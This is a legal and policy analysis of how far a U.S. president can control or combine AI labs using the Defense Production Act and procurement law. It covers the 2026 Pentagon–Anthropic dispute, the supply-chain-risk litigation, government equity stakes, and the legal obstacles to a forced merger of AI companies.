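President Joe Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI developers in October 2023, but only to collect information. His Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any training of a very large model, who owned the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests, which try to make a model do something harmful. For most models, the reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

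Rozenshtein points out that Biden used only the Act's information power, not Title I. Republicans still called the order overreach. Critics argued that Congress had passed the Act to secure supplies for national defense, and that Biden was using it to regulate a new industry without new legislation. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

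The objection had some merit, because safety test results are only loosely related to industry's capacity to supply the military. No court ruled on it before Trump revoked the order. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI, but that would not make every demand under the Act lawful.

### The Pentagon's demand

The first threat to use the Act's stronger powers against an AI company came in February 2026, in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.)

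Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

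In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

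Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the law sets the limits on military operations and that a supplier should not add its own. In January 2026 he ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. According to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

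Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

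### Dropping contract terms or retraining the model

The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein argued that the legal answer depended on whether the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contractual limits or wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restraints built into the model.

The first demand is easier to defend. The government could argue that it wanted an existing product on different terms, and the Act lets a president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that its limits were part of the service and that it did not offer anyone Claude without them. It could also cite the Commerce Department's exception for buyers who reject a company's regular terms. Rozenshtein quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored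 the government.

A fact that later came out in court also helps the government here. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the two limits on military systems, so removing them would not have changed the software.

Forced retraining looks much more like an order to make a new product, which the Defense Production Act may not allow. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept this, especially under the major questions doctrine. He compared such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI was relying on a general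 statute about court orders, while the Defense Production Act gives the government power to compel companies.

An order to retrain a model would also raise a free speech question. If a company expresses its values through how it trains a model, the order might force it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training counts as expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of the algorithmic choices websites make as protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

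Rozenshtein expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest, because disobeying the Act is a crime, and to immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. He also thought Hegseth's threat might work even if the legal argument for it was weak, because it only had to be credible enough to change the company's behavior.

### The blacklist

Anthropic did not give in. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Trump and Hegseth did not invoke the Act. The next day they announced three measures on social media:

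- Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out.
- Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work was unrelated to defense.

Trump added that if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. Agencies began blocking Claude within hours.

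The formal designation followed on March 3 under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems because "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers a similar risk from "any person".

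The designation treated Claude as too dangerous to use, whereas the Defense Production Act order Hegseth had threatened would have treated it as essential to the military. Negotiations continued, and on March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

The measures worried companies outside defense. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government's main tool was its power as a buyer, and it had not taken possession of anything.

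### Why Anthropic mostly won in California

Anthropic sued twice on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco it challenged the first designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that restored the situation as it was before February 27 but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

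On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything.

#### Speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing someone for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same even without the speech.

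The government's lawyers argued that it acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term. Lin disagreed, noting that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and had praised the product. The record showed no concern about supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in a memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press.

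The threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened the government's case against Anthropic. Lin wrote that officials who considered Claude essential to national security one week could hardly have believed its maker was a saboteur the next. She also noted that, starting in April, the government had discussed working with Anthropic on sensitive uses of its new model, Mythos.

At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

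#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work, along with its reputation, and received no notice of the reasons.

A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's assessment contained a basic mistake. He had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon tested each new version and decided whether to use it. By August the government no longer defended that claim and instead argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, which Lin considered a risk with any AI supplier.

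#### The statutes

The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Its lawyers suggested that he could not have meant it literally, since he had no such power. Lin answered that Hegseth had issued an order, effective immediately, and never withdrawn it.

She found that the designation did not fit the 2010 law, because sabotage is covert and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to explain to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but he did not mention any in his letters. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

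In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the parallel case. The uncertainty is a fair reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon do, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

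### Why the steel-case claim failed

Anthropic lost completely on one claim, that Trump's order to the agencies was ultra vires. It relied on the test Justice Black applied to Truman's seizure of the steel mills, arguing that neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorized the order.

Lin rejected this for two reasons. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes as examples but had not claimed that Trump violated any particular one, and under *Dalton v. Specter* exceeding a statute is not enough for a constitutional claim. Anthropic also had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever authority the Constitution itself gives a president, and its few references to Congress's control of spending did not show this.

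The facts were also much less favorable to Anthropic than the 1952 facts were to the steel companies. Truman had sent an official to take control of private property. Trump's order told his own agencies to stop using a product, and presidents ordinarily have considerable power over how agencies work. Hegseth's ban on contractors was closer to the steel seizure because it gave orders to private companies about their private business. Anthropic challenged that ban under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government barely defended it.

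The steel case still helped Anthropic against the government's objection that a court cannot declare a president's order unlawful in a suit for relief against him. Lin cited the case in reply because Trump was not a defendant and she was only stopping agencies from carrying out the order.

If a president threatens a company, the company may therefore do better with ordinary claims about speech, fair procedure and agency power than with the 1952 steel case. But Anthropic's speech claim depended on what officials had written and posted. It would have been much harder to prove if they had given a plain military reason and not mentioned the company's politics.

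### The appeals court in Washington

Anthropic filed the second lawsuit directly in the D.C. Circuit, which reviews designations under the 2018 law. It asked the court to suspend the designation during the case, and three judges refused on April 8. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), they accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and agreed to hear the case quickly. But they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

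On September 25 the same D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

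On the speech issue, the court accepted the argument that Lin had rejected and attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors | Designation under the 2018 law |
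| First ruling | March 26: injunction for Anthropic | April 8: no stay |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on speech, due process and statute, but not on the steel-case claim | September 25: for the government |

The two courts were deciding slightly different questions. The 2018 law does not require the source of the risk to be an "adversary", a requirement that had been a large obstacle for the government in California. The Washington judges were also reviewing only a decision about the military's own suppliers, not the wider ban. But both courts looked at the same events, so their views of why the government acted are hard to reconcile. The Washington decision does not bind Lin, whose rulings go to a different appeals court.

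Critics of the September ruling mostly attack its reading of the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, and that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. The worry is reasonable, because if refusing a contract term can make a company a security risk, the government gains a strong bargaining tool against every supplier without having to use the Defense Production Act.

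On October 13 Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that they would probably agree to do so. Morse noted that the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, the government also restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The two supply chain laws cover what agencies buy, directly or through contractors, so the government would need another legal basis to limit what a company offers the public.

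### Government shares in companies

The Trump administration has also gained influence over companies by acquiring shares in them. These deals differ from seizures because the companies agreed to them, although some had little practical choice.

The first involved U.S. Steel, one of the companies Truman had seized. In June 2025 Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy it on condition that the government receive a "golden share". The share carries no ordinary ownership stake, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, and moving production or jobs abroad.

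Trump had this leverage because section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets a president block a foreign purchase that threatens national security. The government can also approve a purchase on conditions that reduce the threat, though it is less clear that a veto over a company's name does so. This power depends on a foreign buyer or investor, so it would give a president little leverage over an AI lab with only American owners.

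In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but not yet received, and the rest came from a program for secure military chips. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

Lawyers questioned whether Congress had authorized the government to turn grants into purchases of shares. The 2022 act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees to build chip factories, and does not mention buying shares. The government's best argument is that the act also lets the commerce secretary make other agreements on terms he considers appropriate. The opposing argument is that Congress approved the money to get factories built, and a company could have less reason to build them if its grant became a purchase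 of shares.

A court may never rule on these doubts, because Intel accepted the deal and had no reason to sue, and a competitor or taxpayer would struggle to show standing.

The government has also talked with AI companies about taking stakes in them. Intel's deal would be hard to copy because AI labs usually have no unpaid factory grants to exchange for shares. Officials would have to find other money that Congress had approved for the purpose, or persuade the company to give up shares in return for something else, such as a contract or a permit. But an agency generally needs authority from Congress to charge for a permit.

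### Trump's claim that existing law is enough

In September 2026, Trump said that the Defense Production Act and other security laws already let the government deal with AI threats. Events that year partly supported his claim. Later that month, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a leading AI company from military supply, but the case was about the government's power to stop buying. No court had decided whether the Act could force an AI company to supply a model on terms it had refused, or to change how it trained one.

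In November The Washington Post reported talk of using the Act over Nvidia's leadership. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use for training, and a president could plausibly use Title I to decide which customers got them first. But Title I doesn't mention choosing a company's executives. Even at Air Associates in 1941, the Army could not replace the managers without the directors.

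## Could a president order AI labs to merge without a new law?

No existing law lets a president order two AI labs to merge. A president can use existing laws to control some of what a lab does, most clearly how it uses its computers, and could press the companies to agree to the rest. No court has ruled on an order like this. According to Phillips, experts warn that nobody has tested the government's Cold War-era powers on the most advanced AI models.

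### Who expects the government to combine the labs

In the scenario AI 2027, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, a fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the American race to build superhuman AI. In one of the two endings, the government combines the country's leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources. Earlier in the story, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from lagging companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The forecasters expect serious legal trouble if the other chief executives resist, and suggest that the government might buy their cooperation.

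The Act does not support that plan as written. Since Congress let Title II expire in 1953, officials can tell a company how to use its data center but cannot give the data center to a competitor.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a single government-controlled project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It suggests that the Defense Production Act might make such a project possible. It also cites a 2024 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, wanted Congress to create and fund the program, so its proposal does not depend on what a president can do alone.

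Other writers expect the government to gain control gradually while the labs stay in private hands, which some of them call soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages. The government first requires information about models and data centers, then makes some training or releases depend on its permission, and finally brings the labs into classified work and directs part of their capacity. The government would consider a formal takeover only if these steps failed or a crisis hit. According to the article, a takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution that would be hard to settle quickly.

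People also disagree about whether a takeover would be a good idea. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A few months earlier, Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. Neither argument settles who could order a takeover. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, but it gives a president no power because it is only a draft.

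### Six orders inside one merger

A president would need at least six separate orders to combine OpenAI and Anthropic under one board, and each order would need its own legal basis. Rozenshtein and Baker have written about what the Defense Production Act can make a company supply, but they were not writing about mergers. The last column of the table therefore separates their conclusions from inferences based on the laws themselves.

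| Order | Best available law | Main weakness | Where it probably falls in Jackson's categories | Basis for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training models separately | Defense Production Act, allocation | The power is for meeting defense needs, and closing down a competitor's research may not be one | Authorized for a limited cap; doubtful for a permanent ban | Inference from the Act and the Commerce Department's rules |
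| Hand over weights and code | Defense Production Act, compelled contracts and allocation | The Act may not cover something a lab does not sell | Doubtful for a copy to the government; probably against Congress's will for a transfer to a rival | Baker and Rozenshtein on new products; inference on the transfer |
| Pool computing power | Defense Production Act, priorities and allocation | The government cannot take possession | Authorized, if the computing serves a defense need | Rozenshtein on the breadth of allocation; inference on pooling |
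| Reassign staff | None | The Act's priority power excludes employment contracts | Against Congress's will | Inference from the Act |
| Replace boards or transfer shares | None for an American-owned company | Existing laws cover plants, goods and land | Congress's silence at best | Inference from the laws |
| Pay the owners | The permanent fund for court judgments | It may not cover a taking that nobody had authority to order | Depends on the authority for the taking | Inference from Supreme Court cases and spending law |

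#### Computers and training

The government could redirect computing power without sending Anthropic any order. It could sign a contract with OpenAI for a military model and give the contract the top priority rating, DX. OpenAI would pass the rating on to the cloud companies that supply its computers. Any that also served Anthropic would have to put OpenAI's military work first, so Anthropic could lose much of its computing power. But the rating would cover only what the military contract needed, so OpenAI could not use it to get computers for its ordinary products.

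An order to stop training is harder to justify. The Commerce Department's rules do allow it to stop production of an item or cap the use of a resource, so a temporary limit on training might be legal if the military needed the same chips. But the rules also require the department to spread the burden fairly, which would be hard to reconcile with a permanent ban on one company's research.

#### Weights and code

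Officials could use the Act's information power to inspect a model. The Act bars them from disclosing information that a company asks them to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would be against the interest of national defense. Government lawyers could cite that exception to justify giving Anthropic's weights to OpenAI. That reading would turn a rule about disclosing information into a power to transfer a company's most valuable property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government might also owe Anthropic a lot of money.

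Anthropic would argue that Congress has rejected such transfers, because it let the Act's requisition power expire and has never restored it. The government could answer that letting a power expire is different from prohibiting it, and that Congress wasn't thinking about software in 1953. Anthropic has the better argument, especially under Justice Frankfurter's test in the steel case, because Congress deliberately chose which parts of the Act to keep.

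#### Staff

The Act provides for a reserve of industry executives "who could be called to government service", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but they are volunteers. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would prevent even Congress from simply assigning civilian engineers to a company. The ruling on the 1946 coal seizure allowed a court to punish the miners' union for striking against the government, but it did not stop individual miners from quitting.

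#### Boards, shares and payment

A president who wanted a new board at OpenAI would also have to deal with the OpenAI Foundation. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, explains that this nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. Google DeepMind presents a different problem because it is part of Google and has no separate public shares to transfer.

Justice Douglas argued in 1952 that only Congress could authorize a seizure because only Congress could pay for it. In 1956 Congress created a permanent fund for paying court judgments against the United States, so owners who win a claim for compensation no longer have to wait for Congress to approve the money. But under the *North American* decision of 1920, the government owes compensation only if the official who took the property had authority from Congress, and the fund does not give a president that authority.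 Officials also generally break the law if they promise money that Congress has not appropriated.

### Three versions of the order

#### In peacetime, citing no statute

In the simplest case, the president cites the Constitution and orders the secretary of commerce to combine the companies. But executive orders do not bind the public by themselves, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* points out about a different AI order. The companies could refuse, and the secretary would then need legal power to make them comply.

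A merger order that admittedly had no statute behind it would be the easiest kind for the companies to defeat, because they could make the same constitutional claim as the steel companies. The order would fail under Justice Black's rule. It would also do badly under Frankfurter's approach, since presidents have no practice of merging companies on their own authority. Even Wilson relied on a statute when he unified the railroads, and they kept their separate owners.

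#### In a declared emergency, citing the Defense Production Act

Suppose intelligence agencies report that China is about to overtake the American labs, and the president declares a national emergency and cites the Defense Production Act. The declaration would add little, because Title I does not currently require one, though a June proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require one for some Title I powers. If Congress lets the Act lapse on December 11, 2026, the president could not rely on it until Congress renewed it.

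With the Act in force, the companies would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, as Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do if it faced a smaller demand. Their case would be harder if the president issued the order directly, because they might have to meet the stricter ultra vires test.

The government could say that presidents already use the Act for much more than weapons. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that it has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". But Grabow mostly objects to subsidies, which companies can turn down. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, finds that earlier presidents used the Act for physical supply and production crises, and argues that parts of Biden's AI order exceeded it, even though Biden had only asked for information.

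A court could uphold the part of the order about computing power and block the transfer of weights, staff and shares. Anthropic would then remain a separate company but with less computing power. A president whose real aim was to put one lab ahead of the others might be satisfied with that.

#### In wartime, after a lab refuses an order

The government's position is strongest during a war. If the Pentagon ordered a military model from Anthropic under 10 U.S.C. 4882, the law on compulsory wartime orders, and Anthropic refused, the president could try to take over Anthropic's plant and have OpenAI run it, much as the Army hired the Murray Company to run the S. A. Woods factories in 1942. OpenAI would then be managing both labs, and the president would not have relied on any law that mentions mergers.

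Several things would have to go right for the government:

- A court would have to accept that an AI model is a "product" and that a data center or office is a "plant".
- Anthropic would have to own the plant. Labs rent much of their computing power, so the computers might belong to a cloud company that had not refused anything.
- OpenAI would have to agree to run it, unless the government found a way to compel OpenAI too.
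- Anthropic would have to keep refusing. It could avoid the seizure by filling the order and suing afterward.

If all this happened, a court would probably uphold the temporary takeover, because Congress had authorized it. But the law would not support a permanent merger. The government has to pay rent for the plant, which implies that the owner keeps it. The government may use the plant to produce what the military ordered, but copying Anthropic's research into OpenAI's commercial models would go beyond that.

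All three conclusions about how courts would rule are inferences from the laws and earlier cases. Rozenshtein's analysis supports only the points about the likely response to a Defense Production Act order and the doubts about making a company supply something new.

### How a lab differs from a steel mill

Truman wanted to keep the steel mills running as they were and then return them to their separate owners. A merger order would instead aim to change how the companies work and end their independence.

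jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, compares the two industries from the perspective of someone who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab. Labs resemble heavy industry in needing land, electricity and expensive machines. But steelmakers have a known process, whereas labs keep changing theirs, and much of what makes a lab successful is the judgment of particular researchers. Many of them are already rich, and California law lets them leave for a competitor. A government that seized the data center would not get the knowledge that its staff had never written down.

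Weights, by contrast, are so easy to copy that a forced transfer would be hard to undo. The government could return a steel mill to its owners. If OpenAI received Anthropic's weights, a judge could order it to delete them, but Anthropic could never be sure that no copy remained. OpenAI's engineers would also remember what they had learned from Anthropic's code.

The railroads are a partial counterexample. The government ran competing lines together for 26 months and then gave them back. But the tracks and trains still existed in 1920, and each company still owned its own. The parcel companies that had merged did not separate afterward.

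### The president's best case

Government lawyers would start by arguing that the steel case left open whether a president may take property in an emergency without a statute. Four of the nine justices accepted that a president sometimes may, and two others did not decide. The lawyers would say that Congress has been silent on AI labs, since it has never voted on whether a president may combine them. They would add that the danger is greater than in 1952. A steel strike would have taken weeks to cause shortages, whereas an AI system could help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack before Congress had time to meet.

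They could also cite recent decisions in which courts deferred to the executive branch. The appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic during a war, and the Supreme Court gave weight to security officials' statements when it let construction of the White House ballroom continue.

The companies have two good replies. First, the justices who left room for emergency action were mostly thinking about temporary measures. Frankfurter left open whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. An order to pause a dangerous training run for ten days might fit that description, but a merger would not. Second, if a pause could deal with the immediate danger, the president would find it hard to explain why the companies had to merge before Congress could vote.

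Section 708 of the Defense Production Act covers cooperation between competitors when national defense is at risk, and it makes their agreements voluntary. The companies could argue that Congress considered how to combine rivals' efforts and decided against compulsion. The government would answer, correctly, that a law about agreements does not address mergers. Still, Section 708 is the closest Congress has come to deciding this question, and it favors the companies.

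As for deference, the appeals court was reviewing the Pentagon's choice of suppliers, and the ballroom ruling was about who could sue. Neither decision gave the government control of a private company. A court could fully accept the president's judgment about the danger and still find that he had no legal power to order the labs to merge.

### How fast a court could stop it

The steel companies got a final answer much sooner than companies have in recent cases. These figures count the days from the order or announcement that led to each lawsuit:

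| Dispute | Starting date | First ruling against the government | Most important ruling so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | 21 days | 55 days, Supreme Court, against the government |
| Worldwide tariffs | April 2, 2025 | 56 days | 324 days, Supreme Court, against the government |
| Anthropic in San Francisco | February 27, 2026 | 27 days | 181 days, trial court, mostly against the government |
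| Anthropic in Washington | February 27, 2026 | None | 210 days, appeals court, for the government |

An early court win did not always bring immediate relief. Appeals courts suspended the first steel and tariff rulings within about a day, so the government kept the mills and went on collecting tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled. Anthropic's March injunction remained in force, partly because the government did not ask for an emergency stay.

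The same delay would matter more in a merger than it did in those disputes. The government can refund a tariff, and it returned the steel mills in working order. But officials with access to a lab's computers could copy its weights within hours. After 55 days, the companies might have combined their research teams and begun training a joint model. After 324 days, there might be no separate Anthropic for a court to restore. Trump's demolition of the East Wing is a closer comparison, since it came months before any judge ruled.

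The first hearing would therefore matter most. In 1952 a judge refused the steel companies' request for a restraining order on the morning after the seizure, but AI labs could make a stronger request because much of the damage would be permanent. The Supreme Court's temporary order in the steel case let the government keep the mills but barred Sawyer from changing wages. A judge could similarly let officials guard a lab's data center but forbid them to copy weights, move staff or transfer shares until the case ended.

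### Getting a merger without ordering one

A president might do better to persuade the companies to merge voluntarily. A company that signs an agreement usually gives up its best legal claims, because the government has not taken anything by force. Baker, whom Rozenshtein quotes, writes that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage."

In 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson used this kind of pressure on Bank of America. The bank had agreed to buy the brokerage Merrill Lynch, then considered backing out when it discovered how large Merrill's losses were. Paulson warned its chief executive, Ken Lewis, that regulators could remove the bank's management and board. The bank completed the purchase on January 1, 2009, and received another $20 billion from the government that month. The merger happened without a presidential order, but the bank had already agreed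 to the deal, and its regulators had power over it that the government does not have over an AI lab.

Trump has already raised the idea of government shares in AI companies. In June 2026 he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, but Anthropic was not taking part (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Asked that fall about stakes in both companies, Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). A government that held enough voting stock in two labs could push their boards toward a merger, though owning the shares would not itself merge them.

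#### Antitrust leniency

A merger of leading AI labs would normally face an antitrust review, because federal law prohibits deals that may substantially reduce competition. The government could offer not to challenge the merger, and it has put defense interests ahead of competition before. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission let Boeing and Lockheed Martin combine their rocket-launch businesses into the United Launch Alliance. The commission expected the deal to reduce competition, but the Defense Department said the benefits to national security outweighed that harm.

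Such a promise would not fully protect the labs, because state attorneys general and private parties can also sue over a merger. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), a case about oil companies that had worked together to raise gasoline prices, that informal approval from federal officials does not excuse a violation. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act does offer a defense, but it covers approved agreements to cooperate, and a permanent merger would be hard to fit into it.

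#### Contracts and informal requests

The government can also use its power as a customer to encourage mergers. In 1993 Pentagon officials told defense executives at a dinner that falling budgets would not support all their companies. The Defense Department did not order any mergers, but a wave of them followed, and by its later count the number of major aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5.

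This would work less well on AI labs, because most of their customers are outside the government. A president could still offer one very large contract for a joint project and refuse to fund separate ones. The government has also become more demanding about contract terms. A 2026 Trump memorandum bars suppliers from disabling AI systems the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

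Officials sometimes get results just by asking. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because of worries about cyberattacks and a shortage of computing power. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for labs to show the government new models before release. The Cairo Review reports that some AI executives now believe the government expects this of them. Companies used to such requests may find it harder to refuse a larger one.

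Government pressure on a company can be illegal, however. In *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026), Alan Raul, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that Trump's ban on the company had no legal basis. Judge Lin agreed on most points, mainly because officials had punished the company for speaking publicly. Her ruling gives a lab some protection if officials threaten it for criticizing a merger. It gives less protection if officials quietly offer contracts to companies that cooperate. The September ruling in Washington makes even open pressure over contract terms harder to challenge.

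#### What pressure cannot produce

A president could win in court, or get every signature he wanted, and still end up with a weaker lab. In a scenario jhallard imagines, the government gradually tightens its control over Anthropic. Staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. A few senior researchers leave, which forces teams to reorganize. Investors worry that the government might take the company's technology, so Anthropic struggles to pay for the computers it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats, but by then competitors have moved ahead.

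This thought experiment assumes that researchers would object strongly enough to leave. Some might welcome a national project, particularly in a war, or if they thought competition between the labs was making AI more dangerous. A merger of all the leading labs would also leave unhappy researchers with fewer places to go in the United States. They could still move abroad, start a company or stop working on AI, and a president has little power to prevent that.

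The researchers' leverage may not last. jhallard points out that the labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce because they can quit. If a lab came to depend on 15 executives and many AI systems, the government would have far fewer people to persuade. A merger that would ruin a lab today might then leave most of its research capacity intact.
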